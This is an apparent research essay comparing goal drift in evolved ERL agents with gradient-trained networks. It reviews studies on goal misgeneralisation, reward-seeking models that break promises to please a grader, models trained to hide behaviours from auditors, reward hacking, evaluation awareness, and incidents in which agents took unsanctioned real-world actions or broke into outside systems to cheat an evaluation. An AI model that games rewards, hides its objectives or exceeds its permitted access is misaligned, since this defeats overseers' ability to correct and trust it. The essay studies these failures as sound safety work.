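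An ERL evaluation network adds up its weighted inputs, so it cannot give food a high value when the agent is hungry and a low value when it is full. That would require the weight on the plant input to depend on the agent's energy. The action network turns the current inputs into a move without predicting what will follow. Neither network can represent that selection is acting on the agent.

Some worries about advanced AI depend on these missing abilities. For example, a system might understand that it is in training and behave well for that reason, while intending to behave differently later. An ERL agent could never do this, whatever its goals, so the absence of such behaviour in ERL is no evidence that it is rare in other systems.

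ERL is not a lower bound on how badly more capable agents could go wrong. Trott describes a lower-bound argument about aflatoxins, which caused less DNA damage in rats than in humans, so the effect in rats might be a minimum estimate of the human one. This reasoning fails for ERL because its differences from more capable systems do not all bias the results in the same direction. Its agents cannot plan, which may make some dangers look too small, but they also mutate randomly, which may make the decay of goals look too large.

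### A weight that no longer matters

The biggest difference for shielding is what happens to a weight after it stops affecting success. Take an evaluation weight for plants with a value of 0.6, and suppose that mutation adds a random amount to it in each generation, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The random steps partly cancel out, so the spread grows with the square root of the number of generations. After 1,000 generations without selection it is

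0.05 × √1000 ≈ 1.6

Now suppose that selection still pulls the weight 10% of the way back to its best value in each generation. The spread settles at the point where selection removes as much variation as mutation adds:

0.05 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.11

The table also includes some weaker pulls and two cases of gradient descent. In all of them the weight starts at its best value, 0.6.

| What acts on the weight | Change after 1,000 generations or updates | Chance that the liking has become a dislike |
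|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | Spread of 1.6 | 35% |
| Mutation and a pull of 0.1% | Spread of 1.0 | 28% |
| Mutation and a pull of 1% | Spread of 0.35 | 5% |
| Mutation and a pull of 10% | Spread of 0.11 | Less than 1 in a million |
| Gradient descent, zero slope | None | 0 |
| The same, with weight decay of 0.1% per update | Falls to 0.22 | 0 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo list a mutation rate of 0.05 among their settings, but that could be the probability of a change instead of its size. ERL's genome also encodes each weight within a limited range, so a real weight could not drift indefinitely, although it could still cross zero. Even so, the table suggests that a goal is likely to reverse only if good behaviour removes almost all selection on it, since a pull of only 1% preserves the liking in about 95% of cases.

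The table shows the spread between separate lines of descent. Agents within one small population differ less because they share recent ancestors. By a standard result for unselected genes, the spread within a steady population of 50 would be only about 0.05 × √50, or 0.35, while the population's average could have moved much further. Ackley and Littman compared genes within populations, so a group of agents could look fairly uniform by their measure even after its shared goal had drifted a long way.

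Gradient descent has no mutation step, so a weight stays the same when its gradient is zero. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. A weight with zero gradient then shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. This need not alter an ERL agent's goal, because the overall scale of its evaluation weights has no effect on what it learns. The goal would change only if some weights shrank while training maintained others.

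Good behaviour can protect a goal from correction under either process, but afterwards mutation damages the goal while plain gradient descent preserves it. Preservation is not always better. If a network acquired a crude objective early in training and then became so skilled that the objective stopped affecting the loss, gradient descent could leave the crude version in place. Training also starts from random weights, and a weight with zero gradient throughout training keeps its starting value, so repeated runs can end with different values for such weights even without drift.

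Bullock's distinction between secure and insecure models suggests how far to trust this comparison. A program that checks whether a rug will fit in a room is secure, because it relies on geometry so well established that the program hardly counts as a model. A program that predicts whether the owner will like the rug is insecure, because it relies on unsettled theory. The arithmetic of unselected random change is secure and applies to any system that has such change, but predicting which weights of a large network will stop affecting success is much closer to the insecure kind.

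### Where gradient training comes closer to drift

Real training usually estimates the slope from a small batch of examples to save time, so each update includes some noise. Unlike mutation, this noise cannot move a weight that has no effect on any example, because the slope for that weight is zero in every batch. But it can move a weight if changing that weight lowers the loss on some examples and raises it equally on others.

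In reinforcement learning, noise can also move weights that affect an agent's behaviour but not its score. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally good actions, and a single weight sets the chance of choosing the first through a logistic curve. Luck makes each result one unit better or worse than expected. If the chance starts at 50% and the step size is 0.1, each early update moves the weight up or down by 0.05, about as much as a mutation in the example above. Updates typically get smaller as the preference grows stronger, but after many of them the agent could have a clear preference that does not improve its score. Developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, which slows this drift, while many evolutionary simulations keep the mutation rate constant.

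Weights in a large network also serve many tasks, so training on one task can change a neglected goal much faster than drift does. Suppose the weight of 0.6 no longer matters for its original task, but a new task works best when the weight is −0.4. If each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the weight becomes negative at the ninth update. Mutation alone would reverse it within nine generations in about 3 cases in 100,000. Interference from another task also pushes the weight in the same direction in every run, so repeated runs could all end with the same damaged goal. Sharing weights can just as easily protect a goal, if the other tasks work best with the weight near 0.6.

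Later stages of training make such interference more likely. Developers typically train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate good answers or earn high ratings, and often to solve problems for reward. Each stage has its own loss and examples. If an earlier disposition never affects the loss in a later stage, nothing in that stage corrects damage to the disposition. This resembles the part of shielding in which selection stops maintaining a goal, except that training on new tasks makes directed changes, while mutation is random.

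A new training stage can also invalidate what researchers learned before it. Steel discusses interventions that change the structure of the system they are meant to improve. In one of his examples, which Trott recounts, an irrigation project let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year, and at first most villagers benefited. But the second crop required a quick harvest, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and poorer villagers lost wages. A training stage that developers add to correct a model's goals could likewise change which weights affect success, so that an earlier finding about those goals no longer applies.

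### Does the choice of outer loop matter in practice?

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez trained networks to balance a pole on a moving platform, some with a genetic algorithm and some by gradient descent. Both kinds kept the pole up for the maximum of 1,000 steps. The researchers then recorded the networks' responses to 10,000 states drawn evenly from the range of possible states. The two kinds of network had clearly different response distributions, with a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. The two kinds still agreed on whether to push left or right more often than chance would predict.

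Many of those states would probably never occur while a skilled network was balancing the pole. The differences may therefore come largely from situations where errors had little effect on either outer loop, although the comparison does not separate these from ordinary states. When the task was to learn which attributes belong to plants and animals, both methods produced networks that learned broad categories before narrow ones. Since changing the outer loop altered the exact responses on one task but preserved the order of learning on the other, applying a result from ERL to trained networks requires evidence about that particular result.

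### Training that selects among models

Some modern methods do compare populations of models. Evolution strategies make many copies of a network, add random noise to each copy's weights, and score the results. The update combines the noise from all the copies, giving more weight to noise that led to higher scores. A typical form is

new weights = old weights + α × average of (r<sub>n</sub> × ε<sub>n</sub>)

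where ε<sub>n</sub> is the noise in copy n, r<sub>n</sub> is its score relative to the others, and α is a step size. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this approach to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that they needed only 30 copies, although researchers had long assumed that the method required thousands.

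Evolution strategies are less like natural selection than their name suggests. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) point out that the method can count as gradient-based, because it estimates the gradient by testing copies of a network with small changes and comparing the results. The program discards the copies after each update, so no lineages compete. They also showed that a simple genetic algorithm, which uses no gradient, can evolve the weights of a deep network. The genetic algorithm is closer to ERL, though it does not by itself supply a separate network for goals.

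Evolution strategies bring back random drift in weights that have no effect on the score. For such a weight, the average of r<sub>n</sub> × ε<sub>n</sub> should be zero, but with only 30 copies it will usually miss zero by about 1/√30, or 0.18. With an illustrative step size of 0.001, the weight would drift by about 0.006 over 1,000 updates. That is a noticeable change for many weights in a language model, which are only a few hundredths in size. Adding more copies slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

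The usual way of scaling scores can also keep the drift going after a model has mastered its task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the common practice of adjusting the copies' scores in each round to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the copies perform almost equally well, this stretches the small differences between them, including accidental ones, to the same spread as before. Unless the scores are identical, the updates need not shrink as performance improves, whereas under gradient descent they usually do. Random changes can therefore continue after useful correction has almost stopped, which is an important part of what shielding requires.

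Evolution strategies can share a helpful cause with the old simulations as well as a harmful one, so the harmful one alone does not make them worse for alignment overall. Qiu and colleagues found them less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its designers did not intend. This may be because the method favours weights that still do well when slightly altered, so a trick that works only with very precise weights gets little reward. Carse and Oreland suggested a similar effect in their evolved foragers, where learning seemed to remove creatures that a small change in weights would have ruined.

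Other methods combine selection with gradient descent. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes a modern hybrid that shares ERL's name, in which an evolving population of networks supplies experience to an agent that learns by gradient descent. The program periodically copies the agent's weights into the population, so learned skill can enter the population directly, without mutation having to produce it.

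Midler and Pan Vazquez kept the two loops further apart. They selected networks by their performance after a period of gradient learning, but offspring inherited the parent's weights from before that learning. After 4,000 generations on the task about plants and animals, the evolved networks did no better before learning than unevolved ones, but they learned the task in 148 passes through the training data, compared with about 1,600 for unevolved networks. Selection had changed the starting weights in a way that testing the networks before learning would not have revealed.

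Developers also select informally when they train several versions of a model and keep the best. This adds little control over individual weights, because choosing one of 16 versions supplies at most four bits of information, while a single gradient update uses the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Selection can still favour a version whose flaws the developers' tests do not reveal.

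Jaderberg and colleagues' system for capture the flag comes closest to the conditions for shielding in ERL, because its reward values changed at random while copies inherited skill. Applying an argument from ERL to this system therefore requires fewer extra assumptions than applying it to a language model trained in a single run. The comparison also suggests stopping the random changes to the reward values once the agents play well, or at least checking regularly whether agents trained from scratch can still learn from those values.

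## Do trained AI systems show what the simulations showed?

Comparing update rules can suggest which results of the old simulations might also occur under gradient descent, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether they do. Researchers have repeatedly trained networks that appear to pursue something other than the training objective, and have seen them go wrong in new conditions. They usually infer a network's objective from its behaviour, whereas an ERL agent's objective can be read from its evaluation weights. There is much less evidence on whether objectives decay once behaviour is good.

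### A coin at the end of every level

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test levels the researchers put it in random places.

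The trained agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles on the way. Getting the coin and moving right had earned the same score in every training level, just as reaching a door and reaching something red did in Hubinger and colleagues' maze.

An agent that only runs right will still touch many coins by accident. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come entirely from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

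More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another repeat of the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average score is vulnerable when situations that separate the intended goal from a substitute are rare enough. If only one level in 1,000 separated them, an agent that scored nothing on it would lose about 0.1% of its average score. Training that instead minimises the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score is provably robust.

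These experiments are better evidence about gradient descent than any simulation of evolution is. The researchers specified the training objective explicitly, got the same failure from several random starting points, and reduced it by changing one condition. They also tested what happened when the reward and its substitute no longer occurred together, a test that Kanagawa and Doya did not report for their agents' liking for pitfalls.

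An agent can also adopt something useful as a substitute goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent scored only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained it where chests outnumbered keys two to one, then tested it where keys outnumbered chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This may be because keys gave the agent more frequent guidance than chests. Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues' finding that limited agents often do better with a reward that differs from the designer's. Here the agent's goal seems to have come to differ from the designer's without anyone searching for a better reward.

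It is harder to predict which substitute an agent will learn. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in similar mazes.

Langosco and colleagues inferred these goals from behaviour and explicitly did not claim to have shown mesa-optimisation. An agent could run to the right out of habit, without representing the end of the level as a goal.

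Their agents did have one part that resembles ERL's evaluation network, a critic that learned during training to predict future reward and guided changes to the actor network. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest score just before the wall, but the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got there.

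So the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, and anyone who read the critic as the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Nolfi and Parisi's robots also showed that a teaching signal can mislead when read by itself. Unlike ERL's evaluation network, the critic keeps learning throughout training and no longer affects the agent's moves once training stops. An ERL agent keeps learning from its inherited evaluations until it dies.

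### What a language model expects to be rewarded

A language model can know about its own training, which no ERL agent could. It might therefore learn to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody watching the model's behavior can tell it apart from one that shares the developers' aims.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit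 promise.

The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

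The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also tended to side more with the grader on trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents put users, company leaders and European law in conflict, the models' choices changed much less during training. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please one known authority, and on short programming tasks the method identified that authority each time.

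This is the strongest of the newer results because the researchers changed one belief and measured the effect. But it covers only a few kinds of task, and the promise test compared only two checkpoints. Safety training might weaken the tendency or just teach the model that graders reward honesty.

Højmark and colleagues inferred the objective from behaviour, but they also describe evidence from inside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, showed that the model represented environments that were easy to cheat in differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Anthropic had therefore found a representation that affects what the model does, but representing a grader is not the same as having a goal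 of satisfying it.

A reward-seeking model stays close to what its training rewards, but may depart from what its developers meant to reward. The simulations did not show this kind of mismatch. Their evolved agents pursued things that correlated with success, such as food.

Training a model to reward-hack seems to strengthen the tendency. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained this way, its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the Anthropic study as evidence that the effect could extend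 to sabotaging research. The Anthropic study is evidence about how bad behaviour spreads, but it does not by itself identify an objective inside the network.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise calls reward hacking highly generalisable. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire has built probes to detect this signal. The probes can detect that a model is cheating, but not what it is trying to achieve by cheating.

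### Searching inside the network

Another approach is to give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. They trained a language model on documents about what reward models prefer, and the model then acted on those preferences.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was further trained not to admit it. Another language model investigated each one and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the target model to continue.

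Tools that examined the networks' internal activity did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, made little difference on models trained on example conversations, and did not help on the models with the strongest training against confessing. One tool, meant to make the models more honest by altering their internal activity, reduced overall success to 22.3%. The researchers could check the results because they had put the behaviour into the models themselves, but nobody knows the correct answer in advance for an ordinary trained model.

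Newer tools may be better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained networks to turn a model's internal activity into readable text. Investigators with this tool outperformed those without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to the model's training data. However, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools such as activation oracles, which answer questions about internal activity, do not clearly help auditing agents.

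Success at finding implanted objectives may also be weak evidence about objectives that arise by themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results vary with how researchers implant a behaviour, and that nobody knows whether the benefits of auditing tools carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with an implanted behaviour should keep its other abilities to stand in for a naturally trained one. For Marks and colleagues' model, the paper's comparison of earlier studies lists only how often the target behaviour appeared.

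Researchers have had more success in locating plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports finding representations of future moves inside an agent trained on a box-pushing game, and changing them to make the agent follow different plans. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of tests on the agent's own route and 56% to 81% of tests on the boxes' routes. The network therefore contains plans that affect what the agent does, but a plan to push a box along a certain path doesn't show what objective the plan serves.

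*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment on goals. The researchers ran a language model twice, with either the agent or its goal in a different place in each run, and copied internal activity between the runs. In 456 attempts, changing one layer at a time never changed the model's next move. The model may still represent the goal across several layers, so that changing one leaves enough of the original representation to produce the same move.

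### Do early values last?

Brown and Young came closest to testing what happens to a learned goal later in training. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. An agent might first train for 3 million steps with a red cross as the goal and then for another 3 million with a black ring. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

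After training on a second goal, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not include them. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's worth is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the sum is high enough.

In a simplified version, suppose that all values start at 0 and training stops when the goal's two values sum to 4. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, its sum is already 2, so red and ring each need to rise by only 1, which leaves red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1. The agent will then usually choose a blue cross over a blue ring, although rings were part of its latest goal. The value of cross persists because the second stage doesn't change it, and the value of ring stays low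 because red already provided half of the required sum.

The experiments fit this account well. The researchers fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. Each agent also had only one random starting point, and the researchers inferred its values from its choices.

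In language models, whether a value survives later training seems to depend on what that training teaches. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) finds that later training in helpfulness weakened a model's compassion towards animals, while later training in coding preserved it. This fits the idea that one task can overwrite what another taught, but the study used a single model with 8 billion parameters. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that when the answers people chose between expressed similar values, training on those preferences did little to change the stances models expressed on questions such as immigration. Both studies measured what models wrote and did not locate the values inside them.

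A model may also retain a value that no longer shows in its behaviour. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested this for facts. After learning newer facts, a model could no longer answer questions about some of the older ones, and most of its wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. Yet where it had learned the older facts from repeated statements, it kept about 69% of the original increase in their log-probability. Objectives may behave differently from facts, but this result is a reason not to treat a change in behaviour as proof that training has erased an objective.

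None of these studies tests the decay of goals that Ackley and Littman described. In ERL, the task stayed the same and the goals began to vary because agents no longer needed them. In the studies of trained networks, researchers changed the task or the training data. The o3 run is closer to ERL in that the model became more skilled within a single run, but its tendency to follow the grader grew stronger. That is to be expected if following the grader kept earning reward, so the run provides little evidence about objectives that have stopped affecting the score.

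### When a simulated world turns out to be real

Language models also exploit flaws in the reward in grid worlds much like those of the 1990s. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested them in worlds that safety researchers had designed to expose this behavior, and found that further reinforcement learning did not correct it.

AI systems also failed outside the laboratory in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In July, according to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging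 Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. When Anthropic reproduced the conditions, the models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated.

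These cases resemble a goal that works in one world and does harm in another, since a strong drive to finish a task may be harmless in a simulated network but dangerous in a real one. But a model could also do harm because it mistakes a real network for a simulated one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If the models reasoned their way to the convenient belief that nothing was real, it is hard to separate the mistake from the drive. All of this is an interpretation of what the models did and wrote. The coin game shows more clearly that a learned goal can fail in new conditions, while the incidents show that failures of roughly this kind can affect other people.

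### How confidently can developers rule out misalignment?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown. Its evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately produced misalignment, a review of the training, and tests of the finished models.

According to the report, each of these grounds alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore depends on combining them, which adds less confidence if they share a weakness. Anthropic lists some possible weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

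METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They took on the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and did not have the access to information that the announcement describes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers working on these terms can test the report's reasoning but cannot independently check its evidence.

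Behavioural tests are particularly hard to interpret when a model recognises them. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show how much the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse.

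### What the simulations still suggest measuring

Direct studies of trained networks have better established everything the simulations predicted about objectives that differ from the training objective and goals that fail in new conditions. The simulations came first, but an engineer deciding how to train a network today would learn more from the coin game. The direct studies have not tested shielding, so it remains a hypothesis. What is known about trained networks suggests that a neglected objective is more likely to persist or be overwritten than to decay at random.

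The simulations are more useful for suggesting what to measure. Ackley and Littman tracked the genes for goals and the genes for behaviour separately over a run. Langosco and colleagues could have done something similar by testing the critic at many points in training instead of only at the end. Training keeps correcting the critic, so good behaviour by the actor would not completely shield the critic's errors from correction. But a skilled actor enters fewer kinds of situation, and the critic's judgement of the others could become unreliable without affecting the score. Training a new, unskilled actor with a fixed copy of the critic from late in training would expose the problem, because the new actor would enter those other situations.

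Most language models have no separate part to test in this way, but developers can build one. Hu and colleagues confined what a small model learned from detected cheating to one set of weights, then removed those weights after training. This also prevented some cheating that their monitors could not detect. Developers could use a similar separation to study objectives by swapping the removable weights between early and late checkpoints and checking whether behaviour changes.

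A researcher could also repeat Højmark and colleagues' test throughout safety training. If the model stopped following the grader, the researcher could train it briefly further and check whether the tendency returned faster than it had first developed. A faster return would suggest that safety training had hidden the tendency without removing it.
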